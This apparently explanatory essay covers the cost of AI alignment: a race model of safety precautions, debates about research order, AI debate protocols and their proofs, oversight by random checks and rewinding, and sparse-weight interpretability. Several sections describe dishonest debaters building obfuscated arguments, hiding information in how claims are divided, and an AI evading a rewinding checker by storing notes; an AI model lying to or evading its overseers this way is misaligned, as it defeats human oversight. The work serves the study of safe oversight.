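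Whether a method counts as competitive also depends on the benchmark. In *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano limited his benchmark for the time being to systems that learn by trial and error without an explicit model of the world and systems that plan ahead, as DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero does. He considered these the most likely forms of powerful AI in the short term and particularly hard to align. A method could meet this standard and still leave its users at a disadvantage if a rival found a better way to build AI.

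### How a race affects precautions

Christiano's argument about coordination leaves open how much risk competitors would accept. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman tried to calculate this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), using a simple model in which *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

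A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0, a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, all of them settle on the same level of safety:

*s* = µ ÷ (*e* × *n*), or *s* = 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

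With two teams, µ = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the probability of disaster is 50%. Suppose both teams start at 0.9. If one lowers its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Winning instead of losing is worth 0.9 to it, so it gains 0.009. The team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra 0.01 risk of disaster, an expected loss of 0.005. The gain exceeds the loss, so both teams have reason to lower their safety levels until the two balance at 0.5. Yet both would have been better off at full safety, where each has a 50% chance of building a successful AI, compared with 25% in the race.

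The probability of disaster rises to 80% with five teams and falls to zero with two teams and half the enmity. Knowing the teams' abilities can make the race more dangerous. In the first two-team example, the risk rises from 50% to about 67% if each team learns its own ability, and stays at about 67% if they also learn each other's.

The same formula shows how much a cheaper safety method would help. Full safety costs a team one point of its score. Halving that cost would make differences in ability matter twice as much by comparison, which has the same effect as doubling µ. The two teams would then choose full safety, even though they could still gain speed by skipping it. Five teams would still face a 60% risk, and they would all choose full safety only once the cost fell to a fifth of its original level. The model therefore supports Christiano's view that lower costs make coordination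 easier, but the alignment tax does not have to disappear. The tax that teams will accept depends on how many rivals they have and how much they mind losing. Armstrong and colleagues made the related suggestion that research should favour technical approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage.

Several of the model's assumptions make disaster more likely. The contest ends with the first AI, so a team that finishes second cannot sell its product to other customers. Every precaution slows a team down, whereas in practice RLHF also made models more useful. The teams also make no binding agreements, although Armstrong and colleagues point out that agreements could help them escape the race. The model is too optimistic, however, in assuming that each team knows exactly how much risk it is taking. A real company that underestimated the danger would cut its precautions further. The percentages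 are therefore poor forecasts, but the model shows how teams that understand the danger can still choose a level of risk that leaves all of them worse off.

### Shlegeris's two gaps

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, divides the shortfall of aligned AI into two gaps. The first is between the unaligned benchmark and the most capable system that known alignment methods could produce in theory. The second, which he calls the theory-practice gap, is between that system and what developers can build in practice.

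Shlegeris thinks the first gap exists because many alignment proposals limit an AI to reasoning that people can follow, at least with AI help. An unrestricted system can use any concept that works, including those that people would need years to understand or never could. The gap would be smaller if an AI trained to behave well on tasks people can check also behaved well on tasks they cannot. Shlegeris considers this plausible for systems that learn mostly from human writing, because they might also think in human terms. But he points out that this would be a lucky fact about particular neural networks, and nobody can derive it from the alignment methods.

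The second gap has more ordinary causes, such as the difficulty of getting careful judgements from the people who rate a model's answers. A training method may also not suit the way AI is built. If developers could create powerful AI only by simulating evolution among competing digital creatures, they might have no way to insert the trusted overseers that iterated amplification needs.

A researcher's view of the two gaps largely determines what they work on first. In this invented example, the scores measure how capable safe systems are, relative to a benchmark of 100.

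| Researcher's view | Unaligned benchmark | Known methods in theory | What developers can build now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory is nearly good enough | 100 | 95 | 50 |
| Theory is far from good enough | 100 | 30 | 20 |

In the first case, practical work could raise the score from 50 to 95, so researchers should make existing methods cheaper and more reliable. Shlegeris associates this view with researchers from mainstream machine learning, who expect good behaviour to generalise. In the second case, perfect practical work would raise the score only from 20 to 30, and most of the improvement would have to come from new theory. He associates that view with MIRI. Shlegeris estimated about a 30% chance that, before AI reached human-level general ability, someone would find a method that clearly solved most of the problems with existing proposals. One reader put the chance at about 20% if the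 method could not depend on facts learned from experiments.

Some readers disagreed with Shlegeris about which gap should include problems that require very large computations. For example, an overseer might need to find out whether a system misbehaves on any possible input, which can be as hard as breaking a strong cipher. Shlegeris put this problem in the second gap, partly to emphasise that the first would remain even if all such difficulties disappeared, but these readers thought it belonged in the first. For deciding research order, the readers' version is more useful when the computation required grows exponentially, because only a different procedure can avoid that growth. A constant overhead fits better in the second gap.

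Another reader objected to measuring the cost of alignment by capability at all. An aligned system has to stop when people tell it to, so it will sometimes achieve less than an unaligned one, and its users will want that. A company should not count its model's refusal to write a computer virus as a cost to eliminate.

### Are the requirements too strict?

A commenter on Christiano's 2017 post doubted that his requirements were attainable or necessary. Researchers might spend years looking for a method that stays secure under all conditions and never find one, and the systems that developers actually trained might be robust enough never to fail catastrophically.

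Christiano had anticipated part of this objection. He saw no fundamental obstacle to meeting the requirements, but if one existed, he wanted to understand it so that researchers could choose better goals and governments and other institutions could prepare for methods with known weaknesses. The commenter replied that researchers might never learn that the requirements were impossible to meet. Only conceptual argument seemed likely to show this, and the commenter doubted that such argument often gives definite answers.

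In the discussion of *Aligning a toy model of optimization*, Christiano wrote that when a design problem is impossible, there is often an argument that shows why, though he accepted that researchers might be out of luck. Dai answered with an example from cryptography, which gives some support to the commenter's worry. One researcher can show that a cipher is insecure by finding a flaw, but confidence that a cipher is secure comes mostly from many people failing to break it, and nobody knows how to prove that every cipher above a certain speed must be insecure. If alignment is similar, researchers could fail to find a competitive method without proving that none exists. Anyone who adopts Christiano's requirements therefore needs another reason to relax them, such as a deadline, in case no proof appears.

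In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposes a weaker requirement than "fully competitive safety", which would allow a careful developer to keep up with even extremely incautious ones. He considers "adequately competitive safety" sufficient, meaning that the alignment tax is low enough to prevent people from losing control to AI, given the competitors that actually exist. Almost every developer has a reason to avoid losing control of its own AI, so a reckless one might become more careful after learning about the danger or receiving a safe method from someone else. Similarly, in the race model, two teams choose full safety once its cost has halved.

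Carlsmith also points out that if safety made a system run a thousand times slower, its owner would lose much of the benefit of having it, even without a rival. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, he treats some of the costs of safety as set by the technology rather than by people's choices, such as how much competitiveness an AI loses if its reasoning has to stay readable. He distinguishes these costs from society's competence, which determines how difficult a version of the problem society can handle.

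Carlsmith acknowledges that solving alignment in his sense might not be enough. The developer that succeeds might have too little power compared with its reckless rivals, or its method might be too slow for an ongoing race. He hopes that safe and very capable AI systems would help with these problems.

His standard better tests whether a method will prevent a disaster, but it is difficult to apply years in advance because it depends on how many competitors there will be and how they will behave. Researchers can check Christiano's criterion without predicting competitors' behavior or number, by working out how a method's cost grows. But they may reject methods whose cost would have been acceptable. A constant overhead of 50% fails the 2017 criterion at every size, although a few cautious companies might be willing to accept it.

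## How far has AI debate come from its first proof towards an affordable method?

AI debate is a useful test of both orders of work, because its inventors proved a result about debaters with unlimited computing power and left the cost of real debaters for later. In a debate, two AI systems answer a question and take turns making statements, and a human judge decides which made the better case. Developers would train both systems to win. If honest arguments usually beat dishonest ones, this training should make the systems honest, even on questions the judge couldn't answer alone.

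*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) uses the example of planning a holiday. Alice recommends Alaska, and Bob says that Bali is better. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge follows this one line of argument instead of comparing every destination. Irving and his colleagues wanted debate to be competitive, so their method puts no restrictions on the design of the AI systems. After training, a system can answer questions without debating them, so nearly all of the cost of this version is a development tax.

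### A limited judge and unlimited debaters

Irving and colleagues proved that debate can settle any problem in PSPACE. This class contains every problem that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. One example is deciding whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. The judge needs only polynomial time, but both debaters have to play perfectly.

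Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She has to say how many are in each half of the range. She gives four below 8, which is correct, and three from 8 to 15, where there are only two. Bob challenges the upper half, and Alice has to keep dividing whichever part he challenges. After three more divisions, she is claiming that 15 is prime. The judge checks that number and sees that it equals 3 × 5.

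The same procedure works for a long calculation or argument. If Alice claims to know the result of a million steps, she also states the result after 500,000, and Bob says which half contains a mistake. They repeat this with the half he chose. After 20 halvings only one step is left, because a million is slightly less than 2²⁰. A person then decides whether that step follows from the one before.

An honest debater can do the work in this example because a computer can easily run a million steps, but an exponential number of steps can be too many. To debate how many primes have at most 100 binary digits, Alice and Bob need only 100 halvings, but Bob has to know the true count in each half. The best known counting method takes roughly 2⁵⁰ steps, or about 13 days at a billion steps a second. With 200 digits, the judge would still check only one number, but the counting would take roughly 2¹⁰⁰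 steps, which no real computer could finish.

Later work confirmed that the judge's time is not the main obstacle. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated how much of a debate the judge has to read. Suppose the disputed calculation consists of about a million logic gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob uses 20 bits to name one he says is wrong. The judge reads those 20 bits, Alice's value for that gate and its two inputs, which is 23 bits in total. For a calculation a thousand times larger, the judge would read 33 bits. But their general result again assumes all-powerful debaters.

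Irving and colleagues presented their theorem as an analogy and did not expect practical AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. They wanted to show that a weak judge need not limit what the trained systems can do. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) questions how much this tells us about real AI. However superhuman an AI becomes, it is unlikely to solve the hardest cases of PSPACE problems, or even of NP-hard problems, many of which have solutions that are easy to check once found. The paper therefore argues that the theory should centre on learning. If this is right, the 2018 theorem covers many problems on which no real debater could play honestly and win.

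### Faults that neither debater can find

The case for debate rests on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In 2020, Beth Barnes described experiments with human debaters in which this claim often did not hold. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) recounts that the dishonest debater could build a long, complicated chain of argument that the honest one could not rebut briefly. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

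Suppose, for example, that *x* is the product of two very large primes. Both debaters know from a fast test that *x* is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Alice still claims that *x* is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and *x* into ten ranges and claims of each one that it contains no factor of *x*. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but neither he nor Alice can tell which.

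In the million-step debate, if Bob cannot tell which half contains the only mistake, he has to guess 20 times in a row. His chance of reaching the faulty step is about one in a million. Alice would win almost every debate, and training would reward her for lying.

This problem does not arise in the 2018 theorem, because an unlimited Bob would factor *x*. The theorem assumed away the hard part, which is the mistake Yudkowsky warned about in his account of unbounded analysis. People with ordinary abilities found the problem two years later by trying the method. The episode supports the case for early experiments but not a demand for low cost, since Barnes's debaters were testing whether the method worked at all.

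### Writing out the whole argument

Doubly-efficient debate, a 2023 protocol from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, avoids hidden faults by removing the step-by-step narrowing. Alice first writes out her entire argument. Bob then points to one mistake, and the judge checks only that place. If the argument has *T* steps, the honest debater's work grows as *T* × log *T*, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. When human judgements are consistent, the judge needs the same number of them however long the argument is.

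Alice has to write out the argument in a form that people could check given enough time. In the earlier example, the software company's model would have to explain why every piece of its code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. A model that found good code by a method it could not explain would lose the debate. The protocol also runs whenever someone uses the trained model, with the opponent looking for mistakes but no human judge, which adds computation that the 2018 version avoided.

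Human judgement is rarely consistent, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved a version for judges who disagree. In their example, an AI reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn and must exclude any study with a clear flaw. For each study, Alice estimates how likely a person is to see one. If she says 75% and Bob objects, a group of people assess the study, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

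The number of judgements in this version also does not depend on the length of the argument. It depends on *K*, which measures how strongly small changes in people's answers can affect the conclusion. With the constants in the written proof, a dispute at *K* = 1 needs about 20 million judgements of a single step. A tighter proof would probably need far fewer, and the machine-checked version uses different constants, but nobody could afford anything close to 20 million.

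### Estimating where the fault might be

Writing out the full argument gives up the main attraction of the original proposal, which was that the debaters examined only a small part of the argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) returns to examining only a small part and gives Bob an easier job. He now has to estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be correct, rather than find the mistake.

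Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, assigns a probability to each. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is too high or too low, and says which. She divides that subclaim, and the process repeats until a person can judge what remains. Alice earns a reward for correctly identifying the direction of Bob's error, and the reward is larger when the error is larger. Bob's estimates are also compared from one round to the next, so that he cannot change his position unnoticed.

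Alice therefore gains little by lying when neither she nor Bob can locate the fault. Suppose she falsely claims that *x* is prime, and exactly one of her ten ranges contains a factor. Bob says that each range has a 90% chance of being free of factors and that exactly one of the ten is not. Since Alice cannot find the bad range either, she will probably pick a good one, where the correct probability is 100% and Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the fault in the same way in the next round, Bob will be off by about 1 point, so her rewards stay small.

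This works against any dishonest strategy, on average over many questions, if Bob uses somewhat more computing than Alice. But honest provers can win only with stable arguments, in which small errors in the subclaims have only a small effect on the conclusion. Formally, for some number ρ (rho), if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong.

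Suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. By contrast, an argument whose 20 steps all have to be right has a ρ of 20. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion could have a 20% chance of being wrong.

A prover who has only unstable arguments loses even when the conclusion is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol cannot distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. The restriction therefore makes the method less useful but not less safe. They expect it to exclude many mathematical proofs and suggest asking for machine-checked proofs in those cases.

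The first version of this result, a 2025 preprint, contained an error in its main theorem. The preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, the probability of one subclaim given the answers to others. The corrected paper, dated July 2026, uses the probability of each subclaim alone. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error and are now among the paper's authors. The correction kept the general approach, but anyone who had used the original theorem to argue that a system was safe would have relied on a faulty proof.

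### What the corrected proof leaves to training

The new theorem provides an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training process becomes safe given enough data, time and model capacity. It applies once training has settled to the point where neither debater can gain much by changing strategy. Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob responds to it. If Alice can almost always find stable arguments made of subclaims that she can answer, she will give the right answer to nearly every question. For example, if the theorem's error parameter is 1%, she will be right more than 95% of the time.

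This does not establish how long training will take or whether it will reach a stable result at all. The proof also shows that a suitable Bob exists but gives no practical way to build him. It constructs him through repeated corrections, each requiring the true answers, which nobody could obtain without an exponential amount of computing. The finished Bob would need only a feasible amount of computing to run, but developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds him, or something equally good.

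The computation Bob needs also rises steeply with the number of subclaims in each round, *q*, because he has to consider every combination of true and false answers. It includes a factor of 2³*ᵠ*, which is 64 for two subclaims, 32,768 for five and about a billion for ten. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat *q* as a small fixed number, which keeps the total computation polynomial. Dividing the claim about the drug into 99 individual studies would be infeasible, since the factor would be about 10⁸⁹.

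### A cost that no debate rule can remove

Three months later, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presented a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice again divides her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can win at once by showing that her argument is too sensitive to mistakes. Otherwise, he picks one subclaim at random, using probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument, so he never has to know which one is false. The debate then continues with the subclaim he picked.

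Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 papers on a topic support her, 66 in all. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers support her, so she is lying about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has about a 26% chance of picking one she lied about. If she had claimed only 50 supporting papers, a single lie would be enough to deceive the judge, and Bob's chance would fall to 2%.

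The table extends this example to three levels. Each paper's correctness also depends on a majority of 99 subclaims, and each subclaim's correctness depends on a majority of 99 separate judgements, which makes 970,299 judgements at the bottom level. The last column gives the average number of debates Bob needs to catch a lie if Alice lies as little as possible.

| Subclaims Alice says are true, out of 99 | Fewest lies that change the majority | Bob's chance of picking a lie | Average debates needed, three levels |
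|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 59 |
| 60 | 11 | 18% | 162 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 770 |
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 125,000 |

With 66 supporting subclaims at each level, Bob would need about 270 debates to be 99% sure of catching Alice. Each debate ends with one human judgement, so people would make about 270 judgements instead of nearly a million. If the majorities are narrow, most of this reduction disappears.

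This protocol also has a stronger guarantee than prover-estimator debate, one that applies to every question instead of an average over many. In the earlier protocol, Bob's best strategy could depend on Alice's in complicated ways, but here honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

They also proved that no procedure can do much better. Any procedure that is right 99% of the time needs at least about 57 consultations of human judgement in the first row of the table, and more than 120,000 in the last. These totals include Bob's predictions of what people would say as well as questions to actual people, so they do not contradict the 2023 result, in which the judge checks only one place but Bob has to read the whole argument.

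The limit rests on the assumption that a debate can use human judgement only as a black box, by asking questions and receiving answers. All earlier theory makes the same assumption. Li and colleagues think that getting past the limit requires relaxing this assumption, though they doubt that anyone could examine a person's judgement the way a computer scientist examines a program.

This is the most useful kind of theoretical result for the dispute about research order, because it shows where engineering will not help. A company in the situation described in the last row of the table should look for an argument that rests on more evidence and can tolerate some mistakes, rather than spend years trying to make its debates more efficient. Christiano hoped for this kind of explanation when a design problem turns out to be impossible.

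### Checking an AI without an opponent

Every form of debate needs a second AI that is about as capable as the first and has a reason to expose its lies. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) consider this unrealistic and replace the opponent with random checks. Classical computer science offers ways to check a powerful, untrusted machine, but they require a complete mathematical description of the task, which human judgement lacks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that researches AI risks, accepts a proof of this kind as relevant to safety only if it works with black-box sources of answers, which can be queried but not inspected.

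Suppose an AI reads hundreds of pages of a company's records and concludes that the company broke no laws. It lists every judgement behind this conclusion, then sends a short code computed from the whole list. This commits the AI to its answers, because if it changed one later, the code would no longer match. It then proves that the conclusion follows from the list, and a person checks a few randomly chosen entries.

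This works if a small share of wrong answers can't change the conclusion. If the conclusion stays the same whenever up to 1% of the answers are wrong, a false conclusion must rest on a list with more than 1% wrong. Checking 100 random entries then has about a 63% chance of finding at least one wrong answer. Checking 300 raises the chance to 95%, and checking 460 raises it to 99%. These chances are the same whether the list has a million entries or a billion.

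The method assumes that the AI cannot break the cryptography behind the code. Chen and colleagues also describe versions that stay secure against an AI with unlimited computing power, but in those versions the checker's work grows with the size of the calculation.

No method of this kind can work for every calculation. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, proved that no general method can check calculations with little work when they depend on a black box that gives random answers. The intuition is the same as in the last row of the table. One bad clause among a million can make a contract unsound, and 100 random checks have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it.

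Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy, such as asking several people each question and using the majority answer, could make many tasks more tolerant of wrong answers. This would help with honest mistakes, but much less with a deliberate liar, who could still ruin the contract by falsifying the few answers about a single clause.

By October 2026, *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) had described a version that replaces the cryptographic code and means less work for the checker. A developer can save an AI's state and restore it later, so the checker can ask one question, rewind the AI and ask another. This prevents the AI from adjusting its answers to fit the earlier questions. The method fails if the AI can store notes somewhere that the checker does not rewind.

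Guan and colleagues implemented their method and tested it on calculations from a simple image classifier, which contained between 256 and about 67 million judgements. Across this range, the checker needed a median of about 76 judgements to keep the chance of accepting a wrong result below one in a trillion. That is fewer than the 100 checks in the earlier example, at far higher confidence, which suggests that these calculations could tolerate around 30% wrong answers. With a tolerance of 1%, random sampling would need about 2,760 checks to reach the same confidence.

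Checking was faster than repeating the calculation only when there were more than about seven million judgements. For the largest calculation, checking took an eighth of the time, not counting a one-time preparation step. These timings are for a classifier that answers almost instantly. When each judgement takes a person several minutes, cutting the number of judgements from thousands to 76 would be worthwhile for much smaller calculations.

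### Experiments and use by AI companies

The theory has advanced faster than the experiments. In the 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. Two AI systems argued about which digit an image showed by choosing a few of its pixels to reveal to a classifier that acted as the judge. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The debaters could not lie about the pixels they revealed, which made honesty much easier to enforce than in a verbal argument.

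Experiments with written arguments, several of which used questions about short stories, have had mixed results. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave the judge limited time to read the story and did not find that debate helped. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge, let the judge question the debaters and continued until the judge was ready to decide. Debate then improved the judge's accuracy, and they thought these changes explained why their result differed from Parrish's. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported a further gain in 2024 from training language models to debate copies of themselves.

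Li and colleagues take the language-model experiments of 2023 and 2024 as only some evidence that debate helps certain limited AI judges. A judge who cannot see a short story lacks information that the debaters have, whereas the theorems describe a judge who has all the relevant information but could never work through it. Success with the first kind of judge is only modest evidence that debate would work with the second.

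Most experiments also gave both debaters the same role. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend that one AI (the prover) propose and defend an answer while the other (the estimator) estimates the probability of each step. They also recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover, so that the prover always faces an opponent adapted to its latest strategy. They leave it to future experiments to test whether language models can learn to debate this way.

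In 2025, Irving and three colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tried to connect the two kinds of work by publishing an outline of a safety case based on debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Theirs combines theorems about debate with experimental evidence, because a theorem cannot show that a particular model has learned the strategy it describes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the outline still has many gaps. For example, people may make systematic errors as judges, and a debater may be able to hide information in the way it divides up a claim.

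In the research that Li and colleagues review, the closest example to commercial use is a large training run for mathematical reasoning, which Zhihong Shao and colleagues reported in 2025. One model criticised a proof, and another criticised that criticism. The review does not mention any company that trains its frontier models with a full debate protocol. Mathematics also fits the latest theory poorly, because a proof usually fails if any one step is wrong, and prover-estimator debate would reject most arguments that depend on every step being right.

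## Can an expensive way of understanding a model be made cheap?

In a debate, the judge sees only the arguments that the AI systems present. Interpretability researchers instead look inside a trained model and try to describe what happens there in terms people can follow. A company that could do this well could check a model for deception without relying on anything the model said. Researchers at OpenAI have a method that describes small models unusually clearly but takes an enormous amount of computing. They chose to get clear descriptions first and work on reducing the computing later.

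A language model consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each connection between two units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one affects the other. Ordinary models are dense, meaning nearly all their weights are nonzero, so each unit connects to many others. Many units also respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has units and so has to store them in overlapping patterns.

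### Setting almost every weight to zero

Most researchers try to untangle a dense model after training. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), described a way to prevent the tangling during training. They trained small models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. They gradually reduced the number of nonzero weights over the first half of training, leaving about one in 1,000 in their sparsest models. A unit with so few connections cannot easily share a concept with many others.

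They then looked for circuits, the small groups of connected units that carry out particular tasks. They wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. One depended on whether a variable held text or a set of items, and another on whether a line belonged to a "for" loop or a "while" loop. For each task, a pruning program tried to switch off as many units as possible while the rest still made the right choice. Switching off a unit meant freezing it at its average value, so it carried no information about the code in question. The remaining circuit had to give the correct continuation a probability of roughly 86%.

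These circuits were about 16 times smaller than circuits from dense models of similar overall ability. Gao and colleagues also tried removing the circuit and keeping everything else, and the model did the task badly.

The simplest circuit closes a string, a piece of text inside quotation marks. The closing mark must match the opening one, single or double. Near the start of the model, one unit becomes active at any opening quotation mark, which records where the string began. Another unit is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head, a part of the model that brings forward information from earlier text, uses the first unit to find the opening mark. It copies the second unit's value to the end of the string, where a positive value makes a double mark more likely. The circuit has 12 units and nine connections. Its main components have 41 connections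 to the rest of the model, so even in this circuit, most of them do something else.

A more impressive result came from a circuit that determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the text so far, and treats a high average as a sign that one list is inside another. But the average falls as the text gets longer: two opening brackets give 0.2 in 10 words and 0.02 in 100. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail to close long nested lists properly. The complete model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence of understanding than a small circuit, because the researchers used their explanation to predict an error and then confirmed it in the full model.

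### What the clarity costs

The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and to run as dense models of comparable ability. In Leike's terms, that is an alignment tax of 9,900% to 99,900%. If computing were the software company's only expense, its one-cent answer would cost between $1 and $10.

Much of this comes from the design of AI chips, which are fast because they multiply large, solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the circuitry for these blocks is about 16 times as fast as the general-purpose circuitry. When the nonzero weights are scattered at random, the chip must either multiply mostly zeros or use the slower circuitry. Training also takes extra computation because the program decides which weights to keep by calculating an update for every weight, including the ones it is about to set to zero.

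Gao and colleagues think engineers could recover some of the lost efficiency, such as by preventing units from going permanently inactive during training. But they concluded that these models' calculations could never run as efficiently as dense ones, even on chips designed for them, because such chips would need extra space for wiring. They do not expect anyone to train a frontier model this way. They also had trouble keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Their range of 100 to 1,000 does not show whether the overhead is constant or grows with model size, and the code checker example in the first section shows why that matters.

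The method also takes people's time. The researchers chose three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. At that rate, explaining a million such behaviours would take 4,000 people one year.

Automation can reduce this labour. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then proposed 100 short rules for when the weight mattered, and a program tested the best one on fresh text. The best rule passed for 15% of the nonzero weights sampled from OpenAI's model, compared with 0.4% for an ordinary model trained on different data. In a fairer comparison between two models with the same design and training stories, the rates were 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the dense one. Sparsity helps,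 but most of the weights that have any effect still have no reliable explanation.

### Bridges to ordinary models

A sparse model costs hundreds of times as much to run as a dense one, so nobody will sell it as a product. Gao and colleagues instead proposed using a sparse model to study a dense one. They connect the two with "bridges", which translate the internal activity of one model into that of the other at each layer. They train the sparse model and the bridges until a calculation can start in one model and finish in the other with nearly the same result. Researchers can then find a meaningful unit in the sparse model, change its value and translate the change into the dense model.

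They tried this twice on a small four-layer dense model. In one test, they changed the unit that records the type of quotation mark from "double" to "single". After they translated this change to the dense model, it became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. In the other test, they changed a unit that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon. The dense model moved in the expected direction, though less strongly.

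With bridges, a company would pay for the sparse model once, during development, and customers would use the dense model at its normal price. Gao and colleagues suggest reducing the development cost further by training the sparse model only on a narrow but important subject, such as deception or a model's refusals. Their two successful edits to punctuation fall far short of that, and they called the results preliminary. A researcher who replicated the work in February 2026 also trained bridges but didn't use them for any of the results. Other groups have looked for cheaper methods.

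The proposal would be easier to extend if sparse and dense models tended to solve problems the same way. The shared mistake with long lists suggests that they sometimes do. But Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared a dense model with one in which 75% of the weights were zero, both trained on simple logic proofs, and found that the circuits shared few groups of connections, sometimes hardly more than chance would produce. The two models seemed to use many of the same attention heads, but much of that agreement disappeared when the researchers broke ties between equally important heads at random. They did not use bridges, which train the sparse model to match the dense one, so their result does not rule the method out. It does mean that a circuit from a separately trained sparse model may reveal little about a dense one.

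### Does pruning find the model's own circuits?

The February 2026 replication, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, although the advantage was weaker on one of the three tasks. It also raised a more basic problem by showing that pruning can produce a circuit that the model does not use.

One test used a nonsense task in which the correct next word was "is" after a sentence containing a boy's name and "when" after one containing a girl's name. Training on ordinary stories shouldn't teach a model this rule. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 units that was right more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 units for the sensible task of choosing "he" or "she". With enough units to choose from, the pruning program can create a behaviour by selecting which units to remove.

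Another test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". In every example used for pruning, one name was male and the other female, so a circuit could succeed by matching the pronoun to the first name's gender (the correct rule) or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The full model was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it must mostly have used the correct rule. The researcher ran the pruning program 100 times, and 77 runs produced a circuit accurate enough on the original examples. Many of those circuits used the wrong rule and failed almost completely when the genders matched.

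These experiments switched units off by setting them to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues froze them at their average values. The researcher thought averages might have given more faithful circuits, though much larger ones, and blamed the pruning program rather than sparse training itself. A commenter suggested a stricter test, in which an adversary chooses which of the discarded units to switch back on. If the circuit really is responsible for the behaviour, switching them back on should make little difference.

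The replication affects the argument about research order. Making a method more efficient makes sense once the method works, and researchers have not yet established that a small, readable circuit describes what the model does. Size is the easiest property of a circuit to measure, but selecting for small circuits can make them describe the model less accurately.

### Cheaper methods that promise less

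Several groups have reduced the cost by requiring a weaker kind of sparsity. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) left the weights dense and restricted the model's activity. Each layer has to represent the model's current state with a few features from a very long fixed list. Storing such lists would normally take too much memory, so the program calculates each feature's pattern from its position in the list. The researchers estimate that the model costs 8 to 14 times as much to train as a dense model of similar ability.

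Researchers can also start from a finished model. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaced each table of weights in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, with two sparser tables whose product is nearly the same, then adjusted the remaining weights. The resulting model predicted text as well as one trained to be sparse from the start, and it needed 20.6 million tokens (the word fragments that models read) instead of 2.9 billion. However, about a third of the weights remained, compared with one in 1,000 in OpenAI's sparsest models.

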